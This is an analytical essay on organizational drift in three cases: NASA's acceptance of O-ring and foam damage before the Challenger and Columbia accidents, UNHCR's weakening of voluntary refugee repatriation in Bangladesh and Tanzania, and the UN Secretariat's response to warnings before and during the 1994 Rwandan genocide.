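According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. In the popular version of this account, managers under schedule pressure knowingly risked the crew's lives. Another explanation is groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* describes it as the dominant theory until Vaughan's book appeared. Groupthink fits the silence at the end of the teleconference better than the two hours of open disagreement before it, and one meeting cannot explain decisions that went back to 1981.

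Vaughan also argues that people followed the rules. NASA's procedures allowed waivers, so officials wrote a justification and signed one. Mulloy understood a launch constraint to mean that he had to review the latest data before each flight. On the night before the launch, his manager took part in the teleconference, but when Mulloy spoke afterwards to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program, he didn't mention the dispute. No launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, so he considered it a matter for his own level. People did break some rules. For example, nobody reported launch constraints to the level above Marshall, although NASA's procedures required it. But that was in July 1985, more than a year after NASA had formally accepted erosion.

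Vaughan uses three elements to explain how the accident could happen even though careful people followed procedures. One is the culture of the work group, the managers and engineers who dealt with the joints daily. They expected a new vehicle to have problems, and each decision to accept damage became a precedent for the next. Aldrich later traced the effect in the review papers. A 1984 review discussed erosion quantitatively, papers from early 1985 referred back to that discussion, and later papers only noted each new case as another instance of no concern.

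In the wider culture of production, people throughout NASA and its contractors took for granted that doing a job properly meant keeping to the schedule and budget, supporting claims with numbers, and going through official channels. An engineer who strongly suspected a problem but had no figures was at a disadvantage, even if the figures were missing because nobody had given the tests priority.

Vaughan's third element, structural secrecy, is how layers and specialized offices keep information from people who need it, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. The reduction of 18 pages to one chart is an example. Another is that Marshall did not class erosion as an anomaly, so the system that reported anomalies to Aldrich's office never reported it.

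### Columbia

In early 2003, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit the shuttle Columbia shortly after launch. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident.

The tank was not supposed to shed any debris that could endanger the shuttle. But on the first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Photographs showed foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and staff came to treat the damage as routine maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece came off the same part of the tank that later shed the fatal one. Managers had classified every earlier loss they knew of from this spot as an anomaly, which someone had to resolve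 before the next launch. This time they only asked for a study, and then postponed its deadline until after the next two missions, the second of which was Columbia's.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which they could hardly do without the pictures. As on the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger.

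Vaughan wrote most of that chapter herself, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, so the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's comparison is not independent support for her theory. But the flight records don't depend on her, and they show a second violation of the design becoming routine in the same agency. However, the Board found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one the booster engineers had left, so an organization can come to accept violations of a design without anyone raising the alarm.

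### Drift, gambling or learning?

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next shot seem safer. The Columbia Board replied that only hindsight makes the comparison possible, because a person playing Russian roulette knows the gun may fire. NASA's staff judged one flight at a time, and flights with damaged seals were often followed by flights with undamaged ones. Hindsight is also a problem for Vaughan, who knew which anomaly would destroy the shuttle and picked its history out of many others. Some of the other exceptions NASA accepted may have been sensible.

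Other evidence suggests that people took the risk knowingly. In February 1985 Thiokol's own briefing listed its response to gas passing an O-ring as "accept risk". That July Boisjoly warned his superiors in writing that a field joint could fail and kill people. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation against launching in order to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan's defenders can answer that officially accepting a risk is different from expecting a disaster, and Boisjoly's testimony supports them. He told the Commission that he too had been comfortable with continuing to fly in normal conditions, meaning conditions within past experience. Normalization therefore explains the years of flying with damaged seals better than it explains the decision made the night before the launch. By then the engineers had said that conditions were not normal,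 and Thiokol changed its recommendation only under pressure from its customer.

The hardest objection is that organizations are supposed to revise their rules as they learn. Thiokol's 1984 limit came from a calculation and a laboratory test, which is how engineers ought to set one. NASA also stopped launches, sometimes for months, when inspectors found faulty wiring or cracked metal parts that could clearly destroy a shuttle. The same agency, under the same pressure, could respond well to one kind of problem and drift on another, so a general verdict on its culture is of little use. Catching drift before an accident requires examining the records of a particular exception.

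| Question to ask of the records | Signs of justified revision | Signs of drift |
|---|---|---|
| What supports the new limit? | Tests of the cause under the conditions staff expect | Earlier exceptions that did no harm |
| What would end the exception? | Staff name a result in advance, and stop if it occurs | The result occurs, and staff explain it away |
| Which cases did staff compare? | All of them, including the uneventful ones | Only those with problems |
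| What reaches senior officials? | The doubts as well as the conclusion | The conclusion alone |
| Who can grant a waiver? | Someone with no responsibility for schedule or cost | The manager who has to deliver on time |

An auditor could have asked NASA these questions in August 1985, five months before the accident. The answer on the limit would have been mixed, because the tests were real but did not cover cold weather. The other answers would have been worse. Flights had continued after a ring eroded far beyond the calculated maximum, nobody had compared temperatures across all the flights, the top-level review had left out the warning about cold, and Mulloy was waiving his own constraint. The Rogers Commission judged that the history NASA headquarters received that month was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. The Columbia Board's main remedy addresses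 the last row of the table. It recommended an independent technical authority, with no responsibility for schedule or cost, that alone could grant waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly.

The test fits Challenger partly because its questions came from that case. A researcher would have to apply it to exceptions that ended well to find out how often it gives false alarms. The test is also harder to use when the exception can't be measured. UNHCR's rule that refugees should return only voluntarily, which Barnett and Finnemore offer as a possible parallel, has no equivalent of the 0.090-inch limit, so a researcher would first have to establish what the agency's officials understood by "voluntary" at each stage.

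## How UNHCR loosened the rule that refugees return voluntarily

UNHCR officials wrote a great deal about what they took "voluntary" to mean. Long (2013) traced their thinking through the agency's archives in *Back to where you once belonged*, a review that UNHCR commissioned. The archived papers include proposals to make refugees' consent to return optional.

The rule builds on non-refoulement, the ban on returning refugees to a place where their life or freedom would be in danger. Article 33 of the 1951 Refugee Convention applies the ban to danger because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a social group. Refoulement is a return that breaks the ban.

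UNHCR also looks for ways for people to stop being refugees. *Is return always a durable solution?* (2025), by ICVA, a network of non-governmental organizations, defines the three "durable solutions" that UNHCR recognizes. In local integration, refugees settle permanently in the country that took them in. In resettlement, a third country admits them permanently. In voluntary repatriation, they freely choose to go home, knowing what awaits them, and return in safety.

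The rule against returning refugees to danger (non-refoulement) is separate from the rule that they must choose to return, so a return can satisfy one without the other. The legal scholar James Hathaway argues that the Convention requires only safety, and that a state may send people home against their will once the danger has passed. Under one of the Convention's clauses, refugee status ends after a fundamental change in the home country. The standard is high, and UNHCR invoked the clause only 21 times between 1973 and 1999. Most disputes concern countries that have improved, but not enough for the clause to apply. People from those countries are still refugees, and are supposed to be returned only if they consent.

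Western governments originally wanted the rule to prevent returns. After the Second World War the Allies had forcibly sent back Soviet citizens, many of whom the Soviet authorities shot or sentenced to forced labour. In 1946 the UN General Assembly resolved that nobody with valid objections should have to go home. Its Western members assumed that hardly anyone would choose to return to a communist country. Between 1946 and 1952 UNHCR's predecessor resettled about a million refugees and helped only 73,000 to return.

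### From the refugee's consent to the agency's judgment

Michael Barnett, who co-developed the theory of pathologies, interviewed UNHCR officials in Geneva about what happened next. His Forced Migration Review article *UNHCR and the ethics of repatriation* describes the original test as subjective. Refugees had to agree to return to a country they no longer considered a threat to them. From the 1980s, officials increasingly compared life at home with life in the camps and decided for themselves which was better. In Barnett's account, they came to regard consent as unnecessary if the home country had improved appreciably or showed promise of improving.

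The conclusions of UNHCR's Executive Committee show part of the change. The committee is a body of member states, and its conclusions guide the agency but do not legally bind governments. In 1980 it affirmed that repatriation must be voluntary and gave UNHCR a role in checking that it was. In 1985 it required the refugees' "freely expressed wish" and "conditions of absolute safety", but it also asked UNHCR to keep return under active review from the start of every refugee crisis. The committee also came to rank return above other solutions. UNHCR's 1950 statute had put return and integration side by side, but the committee called return "the most desirable solution" in 1983 and "the most preferred solution" in 1996. Although it kept the word "voluntary" throughout, in 2004 it added that return need not wait for a political settlement in the home country.

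UNHCR's *Voluntary Repatriation* (1996), a handbook for field staff, distinguishes facilitating a return from promoting one. Staff may facilitate a return that refugees have begun themselves, even to a dangerous country. They may promote return, which means encouraging people to go, only once UNHCR judges conditions to be "conducive". Human Rights Watch's *The Handbook on Voluntary Repatriation* points to a contradiction in UNHCR's handbook. One passage requires "the absence of measures which push the refugee to repatriate". Another requires only that UNHCR be convinced that the attractions of home matter more to refugees than the pressures in the host country. Under the second test, refugees can be under some pressure to leave, and an official decides how much it matters.

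Some senior staff wanted to go further. In 1993 UNHCR asked a meeting of experts whether non-refoulement required voluntary return or merely "safe return". A later internal paper proposed a standard of "returnability", based on the international community's assessment of security in the home country. Its author complained that the old doctrine left UNHCR's planning and credibility "subject to the deliberation of individuals, which could be ill-advised". In March 1996 another senior official drafted an annex to the handbook on "imposed return", for cases where refugees had no real alternative to going home. The High Commissioner agreed in April to include it after a further review. Many staff objected. Some argued that repatriation under duress was refoulement and that UNHCR should call it that. The agency never adopted the annex.

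UNHCR also stopped requiring its regional offices to report directly to the protection division. The regional offices tended to favour return, while the division's staff saw themselves as guardians of the rule that return be voluntary. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later recommended the opposite change in reporting lines for NASA.

### The legalists and the pragmatists

Barnett describes a dispute between two groups of UNHCR officials. Legalists, whom Barnett calls fundamentalists, thought the agency's special role was to defend refugees' rights, including against governments. Pragmatists thought that if the agency ignored what governments wanted, it would lose its influence and be no use to anyone.

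The pragmatists had a moral case as well as a political one. Some camps were more dangerous than the countries the refugees had fled. If a host government sent refugees back regardless of what UNHCR did, the agency could at least provide food and transport and watch over people after they arrived. Human Rights Watch's *Ensuring That Repatriation Is Voluntary* gives some evidence that this helped. Many returnees in southern Tajikistan reported that abuses fell sharply while UNHCR kept a visible presence in their villages. The pragmatists also doubted that refugees who refused to return were always choosing freely. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the extremists who had organized it controlled refugee camps in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and stopped people from leaving. One pragmatist complained to Barnett that the "priests" cared more about refugee law than about refugees.

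The legalists worried that if UNHCR helped with forced returns whenever a government made them look inevitable, other governments would have a reason to threaten expulsion. Dennis McNamara, who headed the protection division when the handbook appeared, said later that if the conditions on return obstructed hasty political action, "that is their role".

The pragmatists' argument is strongest when neither UNHCR nor the host government can make the camps safe. It is much weaker when the host government is itself the danger, because that government then strengthens the case for sending refugees home by treating them worse, as happened in Bangladesh.

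### Bangladesh, 1992–1995

The Rohingya are a Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. Myanmar denies most of them citizenship. About 250,000 fled to Bangladesh in 1991 and 1992 to escape killings, rape and forced labour by the army. Bangladesh began negotiating their return while people were still arriving. Its agreement with Myanmar called for "safe and voluntary" returns, but also set a six-month deadline.

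UNHCR at first held to its rule that refugees return voluntarily. In May 1992 a senior official wrote that the agency should be ready to leave if it could not stop an unacceptable repatriation. Dock (2020) cites a UNHCR report that 84 percent of returns in November and December took place without the agency's supervision. Some families said officials had confiscated their identity documents until they agreed to leave. In December UNHCR withdrew from the repatriation in protest.

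International criticism led Bangladesh to resume talks with UNHCR, and the two signed a memorandum of understanding in May 1993. UNHCR gained access to the camps and the right to interview refugees individually and in private. In exchange, it agreed to "undertake promotional activities to motivate refugees to return home". A second memorandum, with Myanmar, promised returnees freedom of movement "in conformity with the existing laws and regulations", but those laws denied free movement to most Rohingya. A UNHCR official noticed the qualification and called it a "minor technical issue".

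The interviews were slow, and Bangladesh grew impatient. In March 1994 its home affairs minister asked for a new approach that would include involuntary returns, and by the end of April the government was threatening not to renew the memorandum. UNHCR's staff in Cox's Bazar, the district where the camps were, warned headquarters that ending the interviews would create "a substantial risk of refoulement".

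In July 1994 headquarters replaced the interviews with mass registration anyway, and UNHCR announced that Myanmar was now safe for return. Refugees who did not want to go had to decline to register, according to *'Primitive people'*, a Humanitarian Practice Network article by Jeff Crisp, a refugee scholar who had worked for the agency. UNHCR now counted anyone who did not refuse as willing, whereas before, an official had to find out that a person wanted to return. Refusing also took courage, because refugees said that officials in the camps beat and jailed people who opposed repatriation.

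UNHCR reported that 95 percent of the refugees wished to return. In a survey by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, 63 percent said they did not want to go back and 65 percent did not know they could refuse. Both organizations had a position to defend, but the 65 percent figure helps explain the disagreement, because registering to return was not evidence of consent among people who thought they had no choice. By mid-1995 about 200,000 refugees had returned.

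According to Human Rights Watch, UNHCR held in June 1994 that the fundamental situation in Myanmar had not changed, but that the violent abuses had ended and the Rohingya now suffered only what everyone else there suffered. Yet Human Rights Watch found evidence of continuing abuses aimed at the Rohingya, including forced labour and the arrest of returnees. Some of UNHCR's field staff also doubted the official account. One wrote in March 1994 that the refugees had better information about Myanmar than UNHCR did. In the first half of 1996, about 10,000 more people fled to Bangladesh, and UNHCR's representative there described them as economic migrants.

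### Tanzania, December 1996

In Bangladesh, refugees could refuse to return, at least on paper. UNHCR's joint statement with Tanzania two years later offered no such choice.

Rwandans had fled to both Zaire and Tanzania in 1994. In November 1996 armed groups attacked the camps in Zaire, and about half a million people crossed back into Rwanda within days. Tanzania then decided that the Rwandan refugees on its territory should leave too. UNHCR's *Rwandan refugees* (1996), a press release of 16 December, puts their number at 535,000 and names only Tanzania as having announced that they must leave before the end of the year. But UNHCR had issued a joint statement with the government. According to Amnesty International's *Rwanda/Tanzania*, the sentence declaring Rwanda safe was worded as the government's view. That distinction probably meant little to refugees who read the joint statement.

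Amnesty International's *Human Rights Overlooked in Mass Repatriation* criticizes the statement for offering nothing to people who still feared persecution. Thousands fled the camps, mostly away from the border. From about 14 December, Tanzanian forces turned them back and drove them towards Rwanda. For several days the forces kept most humanitarian organizations, including UNHCR, out of the camps. By then Rwanda was holding about 90,000 people without trial, including more than 1,000 recent returnees.

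The argument from relative safety had little force in Tanzania, where nobody was attacking the camps, though it had some in Zaire, where people were fleeing gunfire. Long's explanation is that the United States and Britain wanted the region's camps closed, and that UNHCR was anxious not to repeat its two years of inaction in Zaire. Sergio Vieira de Mello, an assistant high commissioner who had argued that returns should be "solution-driven rather than principle-driven", helped to design the operation. Crisp and Long (2016), in *Safe and Voluntary Refugee Repatriation*, report that even people inside UNHCR now widely accept that the operation was refoulement. After fierce criticism, the agency quietly gave up the idea that it could take part in returns without the refugees' consent.

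### Had UNHCR kept the rule before?

Crisp's archival account makes it doubtful that UNHCR kept to the rule before 1992. The withdrawal of 1992, the opt-out of 1994 and the ultimatum of 1996 look like a steady loosening, which would fit the normalization of deviance, but that reading assumes an earlier period of compliance.

About 200,000 Rohingya had also fled to Bangladesh in 1978, and almost all of them were back in Myanmar by the end of 1979. Bangladesh withheld food to make them leave. About 10,000 died in the camps, and one UNHCR official described the policy as "starving the refugees into leaving". UNHCR still supported a quick return. It claimed in public that checking consent was not its responsibility, while a senior official said privately that the procedure was "passively to repatriate them if they do not object". That procedure was very close to the opt-out of 1994. In the early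 1980s UNHCR also went along with returns from Thailand and Djibouti that many refugees did not want.

UNHCR's record before 1978 is not a better baseline. More than a million African refugees went home in the 1970s, mostly after independence or the end of a war, but they wanted to go, so their returns do not show whether UNHCR would have upheld the rule for refugees who wanted to stay. UNHCR failed to uphold it for the Rohingya, who did not want to return.

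UNHCR's practice therefore declined over a shorter period than "gradual erosion" suggests. UNHCR took on the formal task of checking consent in 1980, enforced it at some sacrifice in December 1992, and abandoned it within two years. Field staff objected in writing and headquarters overruled them, so officials knew what they were doing, unlike NASA's engineers, who had drifted unawares into their handling of the seals. Officials had evaded the rule in 1978, but the attempt to change the doctrine was newer, with some officials arguing in the 1990s that the rule was wrong.

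### Did governments force the change?

The simplest explanation is that UNHCR had no choice. By the 1980s Western governments were receiving more asylum applications, and poorer host countries were tired of the cost of large camps. Both wanted refugees to go home, and together they controlled the agency's money and its access to refugees.

Barnett accepts that this pressure was real but argues that UNHCR was "not a reluctant advocate of repatriation". In this account, the agency had favoured return from its early years, but the Cold War had been an obstacle. When that obstacle weakened, officials developed what Barnett calls a repatriation culture, in which return seemed the proper outcome even under poor conditions. UNHCR's *Note on Voluntary Repatriation* (1980), which the High Commissioner submitted to the member states, describes return as "of course the most desirable solution", and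 the states used almost the same words in 1983. This sequence gives Barnett's account some support, but it doesn't establish who persuaded whom, because the High Commissioner may have been repeating what governments were saying in private.

Better evidence comes from cases in which UNHCR's own staff pressed refugees to return. In late 1995 its office in northern Afghanistan cut food rations in a camp for refugees from Tajikistan. The office first told Human Rights Watch that it was correcting inflated population figures, but an official later admitted that some of the cuts were meant to make people sign up for repatriation. In Malawi, where Mozambican refugees were under no particular pressure to leave, UNHCR colleagues across the border complained that the office there wanted to "repatriate at any price". An internal paper from 1995 compared the agency's daily quotas for returns to Soviet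 production drives.

Bangladesh pressed for returns in both 1992 and 1994, but UNHCR withdrew in protest the first time and cooperated the second. Bangladesh's threats had grown by then, but UNHCR had also acquired an office in Myanmar that it wanted to keep, and headquarters had set a target of returning everyone by the end of 1995. Protest sometimes worked, and the 1992 withdrawal had won the interviews. Dock adds that after UNHCR announced in January 1979 how many had died in the first crisis, Bangladesh increased rations and the death rate halved. Crisp dates the announcement to January 1980, which would be too late to explain the improvement, but Dock relies on a report written in June 1979.

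A preference for return does not fully explain UNHCR's actions either. It discouraged refugees from going home on their own to Tigray in Ethiopia in the 1980s, and to South Sudan twenty years later. In Guatemala it tried to delay a return that the refugees' leaders had negotiated. Sometimes this caution was sensible, as in Kosovo, where refugees ignored a correct warning about mines. In all these cases, as in Bangladesh, officials trusted their own judgment of when to return over the refugees'. This fits Barnett and Finnemore's point that UNHCR staff saw refugees as powerless.

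### Syrian and Rohingya returns since 2024

UNHCR's written standard is now close to the original one. According to ICVA, the Executive Committee's latest conclusion on the subject, from October 2024, reinforces voluntariness, safety, dignity and monitoring after return. Non-governmental organizations had wanted it to go further. ICVA's *NGO Statement on Oral Update on ExCom Conclusion* (2024) asked the committee to qualify its description of return as "the preferred durable solution", because the phrase makes governments less willing to offer the alternatives.

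UNHCR (2025) counted more than 571,000 returns to Syria in 2024, some 259,000 of them after the government changed in December. More than half took place while the old government was still in power. ICVA put returns in 2025 at 850,000. It described some of the Syrian returns as voluntary but doubted they would last, because returnees faced insecurity and had few ways to earn a living. These counts do not show how many people had a realistic option to stay. The problem is clearer for Afghans. Iran and Pakistan sent back more than 1.9 million of them in 2025, which ICVA called mass deportation. Beg, Aranguren and Valcárcel (2026) warned in *Voluntary Repatriation or Forced Return?* that displaced people were going back without any legal guarantees.

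Unlike their predecessors, the some 745,000 Rohingya who fled to Bangladesh after the Myanmar army's attacks of 2017 have so far been able to refuse return. In November 2018 the two governments announced the return of 2,200 people and sent buses to the camps, but nobody boarded. Before a second attempt in August 2019, UNHCR asked the refugees on the list whether they wanted to go. None did, and nobody was returned. The legal obstacle from the 1990s remained, because UNHCR's 2018 agreement with Myanmar again promised freedom of movement only under existing laws. Humanitarian Advisory Group's *Repatriation under Parallel Governance*, which appeared in late 2025 or after, judged Rakhine still unsafe for return.

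## The UN Secretariat and the 1994 genocide in Rwanda

The Rwandans whom Tanzania forced home in December 1996 had fled at the end of the 1994 genocide, which began while UN peacekeepers were in the country. Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists organized the killing of Rwanda's Tutsi minority and of Hutu who opposed the extremists. Estimates of the death toll range from about 550,000 to 800,000. Two weeks into the killing, the Security Council voted to cut the peacekeeping force from about 2,500 troops to about 270.

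The main account of the UN's conduct is the report of an independent inquiry that the United Nations (1999) commissioned and published. As Secretary-General, Kofi Annan appointed the inquiry's three members, who had access to all UN files. He had headed the peacekeeping department in 1994, and the members criticized his handling of the crisis.

### Peacekeeping rules and the losses in Somalia

The UN Charter does not mention peacekeeping. Officials worked out the rules for it over decades, mostly in missions that monitored a cease-fire between two armies. Peacekeepers needed the consent of the warring parties, had to stay impartial between them, and could use only minimum force, which usually meant firing in self-defence. These rules supported one another because a small, lightly armed force was safe only while both sides accepted it, and they would stop accepting it if it joined the fighting.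 The Security Council could also authorize "peace enforcement", which allowed troops to fight without the parties' consent but required much stronger forces.

The UN tried enforcement in Somalia in 1993. In June, Somali fighters killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers. UN and American troops then hunted Mohamed Farah Aidid, the faction leader they held responsible, and 18 American soldiers died in an October raid in the capital, Mogadishu. According to the UN inquiry, these deaths made the Secretariat warier of risk and led it to read mandates more narrowly. The American government became more cautious too. A presidential directive of May 1994 listed 16 factors for officials to consider before deploying American troops, as Fair Observer reports. By then the UN had about 70,000 peacekeepers in the field, and member states owed it more than $1 billion for peacekeeping.

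### A small mission with a narrow mandate

Rwanda looked like a much easier case. In August 1993 its Hutu-led government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mostly Tutsi rebel army, signed the Arusha Agreement to end a three-year civil war. The two sides agreed to share power and merge their armies. They also wanted an international force to guarantee security throughout the country, track down hidden weapons and deal with armed gangs.

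A week after the signing, the UN published a report by Waly Bacre Ndiaye, its investigator of extrajudicial executions. The report found that attackers were choosing Tutsi victims solely because of their ethnicity, and discussed whether this amounted to genocide. Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who led the UN's planning visit to Rwanda later that month, did not know about the report. He told the inquiry that he would have reconsidered how many troops to ask for if he had known about it. The Strategy Bridge's *The Twilight Between Knowing and Not Knowing* blames an overstretched Secretariat that concentrated on countries where the UN already had a presence. The episode also fits what Barnett and Finnemore call insulation, except that the information came from another part of the UN.

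Dallaire's team estimated that the mission needed 4,500 troops. The United States had suggested a symbolic 100, and France thought 1,000 would be enough. The Secretariat expected the Council to refuse the full number, so Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked for 2,548. On 5 October, two days after the Mogadishu raid began, the Council created the UN Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR). Dallaire became its commander.

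The Council left out Boutros-Ghali's proposal that UNAMIR help to recover weapons. The troops would only "contribute to the security" of the capital, Kigali, within a weapons-secure area "established by the parties". UNAMIR was also badly equipped. It requested 22 armoured personnel carriers and received eight, of which five were roadworthy.

On 23 November Dallaire sent headquarters draft rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use force. Under one paragraph, ethnic or political killings would "morally and legally require UNAMIR to use all available means to halt them". This went well beyond self-defence. Headquarters never formally answered. Maurice Baril, the Secretary-General's military adviser, told the inquiry that he had thought the draft was good but that headquarters had no procedure for approving such rules. Dallaire took the silence as approval, but another senior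 member of the mission's command thought the rules unrealistic and ignored them, so UNAMIR had no agreed position on whether its soldiers could shoot to stop a massacre.

### The cable of 11 January

On 11 January 1994 Dallaire sent Baril a cable later known as the "genocide fax". UNAMIR had made contact with a man who trained members of the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia. According to this informant, the militia planned to provoke and kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium, which had supplied the best-equipped troops, would withdraw them. The Interahamwe had trained 1,700 men and placed them around Kigali in groups of 40. The informant had orders to register all the Tutsi in the city and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He offered to show UNAMIR a cache of at least 135 weapons if it protected his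 family.

Dallaire wrote that he intended to act within 36 hours and asked for guidance only on how to protect the informant. He said he had some doubts about the man's reliability and could not rule out a trap.

Annan's deputy, Iqbal Riza, signed the replies, which went out in Annan's name. The first told UNAMIR to do nothing until it had clear guidance. Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, the mission's civilian head, answered that the politician who had arranged the contact fully trusted the informant, and that the informant would have to distribute the weapons within a day or two. Headquarters then refused permission for a raid because it would exceed the mandate. Its overriding concern was to avoid anything that "might lead to the use of force and unanticipated repercussions". It told Booh-Booh and Dallaire to take the information to Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, on the assumption that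 he knew nothing about it, and ask him to act within 48 hours.

The instruction followed the rule of consent, since Habyarimana's government had signed the peace agreement and was responsible for public order. But the militia belonged to his own party, and Dallaire had complained to him about arms for his supporters only a week earlier. Habyarimana denied knowing anything and promised to investigate, but he never reported back to UNAMIR. Booh-Booh still thought the meetings had been a good idea, although he heard that the party's president had ordered weapons to be distributed faster.

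The inquiry criticized Annan and Riza for not briefing Boutros-Ghali, and officials for not asking the Council to correct a mandate that, as they read it, left UNAMIR unable to act on such a warning. It did not criticize headquarters for refusing the raid, because the Council had deliberately weakened UNAMIR's role in dealing with weapons. Boutros-Ghali claimed in 1995 that the Council had received the information. Karel Kovanda, who presided over the Council that January, says in *Tracing the Rwanda 'Genocide Fax'* (2014) that it never did.

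### Requests in February

Dallaire kept trying to change headquarters' interpretation. On 31 January he pointed out that the Arusha Agreement provided for peacekeepers to help recover illegal weapons. Headquarters replied that UNAMIR "cannot take an active role" and should limit itself to monitoring (Dobbs 2014, *The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"*). On 2 February Booh-Booh reported nightly grenade attacks, assassination attempts and ethnic killings, and asked for permission to act against confirmed arms caches.

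On 15 February Dallaire again proposed such operations, with the Rwandan police and army in support because neither had the resources to do the job alone. Annan replied that public security was the Rwandan authorities' responsibility, and reminded Dallaire that the weapons-secure area had been established "by the parties". Around the same time, Belgium's foreign minister wrote to Boutros-Ghali to support a stronger mandate. The inquiry found no sign that the Secretariat gave this proposal serious attention.

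Boutros-Ghali was more concerned about delays in forming the shared government. In January and March, he warned Rwanda's leaders that the UN would withdraw unless they made progress. But the extremists wanted the UN to leave, so the threat may have encouraged them to obstruct the agreement. On 5 April the Council extended the mission for just under four months and made further support conditional on progress with the agreement.

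### The cease-fire and the cut in the force

On the evening of 6 April, attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane as it came in to land, killing everyone on board. Within an hour the presidential guard was setting up roadblocks. The next morning Dallaire telephoned Riza to say that UNAMIR might have to use force to save the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana. Riza confirmed that the troops were not to fire until fired upon. Rwandan soldiers found her about an hour later and shot her. They also murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, including those who had gone to her house to protect her.

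On 8 April Booh-Booh and Dallaire described a "deliberate" and "very well planned" campaign of terror that included the massacre of Tutsi, and asked whether the mandate was still valid. Yet both soon concentrated on restoring the cease-fire between the government's forces and the RPF, as did the Secretariat and the Council. There was a real war, and UNAMIR's mandate assumed a peace between its two sides, but a truce between armies would not necessarily stop soldiers and militias from killing unarmed civilians. The inquiry called this reading of events "a costly error of judgment". It resembles what Barnett and Finnemore call bureaucratic universalism, because officials treated a genocide as the kind of two-sided war that peacekeeping usually deals with.

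Belgium decided to bring its troops home and lobbied for the whole UN force to leave. Some Belgian soldiers had been guarding about 2,000 people at the École Technique Officielle, a school in Kigali. When the Belgians left on 11 April, Rwandan soldiers and militiamen waiting outside massacred many of those people.

On 13 April Nigeria proposed a Council resolution to strengthen UNAMIR. The same day, the peacekeeping department drafted two options, to keep the force for three weeks without the Belgians, on condition of a cease-fire, or to reduce it immediately. On 18 April the department told the mission that it intended to raise the possibility of total withdrawal, because no cease-fire was in sight. Dallaire argued for keeping at least 250 troops. The Secretariat added reinforcement to the options on 19 April, but Boutros-Ghali's report to the Council did not recommend it. He has said that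 his spokesman made clear that he preferred reinforcement. On 21 April the Council voted unanimously to reduce the force to about 270.

On 29 April, Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to reconsider and to think about using force. By then an estimated 200,000 people had died. On 17 May the Council approved a larger force of a planned 5,500 troops, but governments were slow to supply them. UNAMIR had only 550 troops by 25 July, a week after the RPF had taken control of most of the country.

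### Barnett's argument

Barnett worked at the US mission to the UN in 1993 and 1994 and covered Rwanda during much of the genocide. He initially opposed intervention himself, according to the Publishers Weekly review of his 2002 book, *Eyewitness to a Genocide*.

In the book, Barnett argues that in the weeks before the genocide UN officials knew, or had good reason to suspect, that crimes against humanity were taking place in Rwanda. But they had learned from the UN's culture that they had a duty to protect the organization by upholding the rules of peacekeeping and avoiding a failure that could ruin its reputation. An official who accepted that duty could conclude that staying out was right, even while knowing that people would die. Barnett attributes the inaction to this moral reasoning rather than to incompetence or cynicism. He does not think it excuses the officials, and he holds the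 UN partly responsible.

His experience helps him explain how inaction could seem right at the time. It could also bias his account, since he may have attributed to the Secretariat reasoning he had followed as an American official.

### How much did officials know?

Documents made public since Barnett wrote make the informant look less reliable. Dobbs identifies him as Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, a former driver with a Tutsi mother and a Tutsi wife. His superiors suspected him of selling the militia's weapons for his own profit, and he later joined the RPF. Belgian intelligence dismissed his information about weapons. The French embassy found his account plausible but warned that it might be disinformation meant to discredit Habyarimana. Dallaire testified in 2004 that he had proposed the raid largely on instinct, because nobody had yet corroborated the information.

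The international tribunal that tried leaders of the genocide found that the army had armed and trained the Interahamwe from late 1993. But its judges were not convinced that the purpose was to exterminate the Tutsi, as Turatsinze had said, rather than to prepare for renewed war with the RPF. The tribunal also found lists of suspected opponents of the regime, but according to the National Security Archive (2014), a research institute that collects declassified records, it found none based on ethnicity alone.

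UNAMIR quickly checked part of the story, however. On 12 January Turatsinze showed a peacekeeper about 50 rifles at the ruling party's headquarters, and the next evening he led UNAMIR to three more caches. The UN also had warnings from other sources. In December Boutros-Ghali had sent an official to warn Habyarimana that the Secretary-General knew of plans to kill members of the opposition. On 6 January Dallaire had reported that well-organized killers had murdered 55 men, women and children in November and that it could happen again.

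The mission's reports were not consistently alarming. In late February, after the murder of two politicians, Booh-Booh wrote that UNAMIR had no conclusive evidence that the latest violence was ethnically motivated, and Dallaire told Western ambassadors much the same on 2 March. These assessments make it hard to maintain that New York knew a nationwide genocide was coming. The evidence does support Barnett's weaker claim that officials had good reason to suspect organized killing. After the cable of 8 April, doubts about one informant no longer justified discounting the danger.

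### Were officials only anticipating a refusal?

A more damaging objection is that officials wanted to do more but knew that the Council would refuse. If so, their caution came from the member states, and we need not suppose that UN culture had changed their sense of duty.

The Security Council had removed recovering weapons from the mission's mandate, and the United States and other permanent members pressed the peacekeeping department daily to avoid another Somalia. Dobbs faults Annan and Riza for not supporting their commander, but concludes that the Secretariat carried out the wishes of the Council's most powerful members. Those members had some knowledge of the crisis, because UN officials had briefed the United States, France and Belgium. Even in early May, no delegation supported enforcement without the consent of both Rwandan parties.

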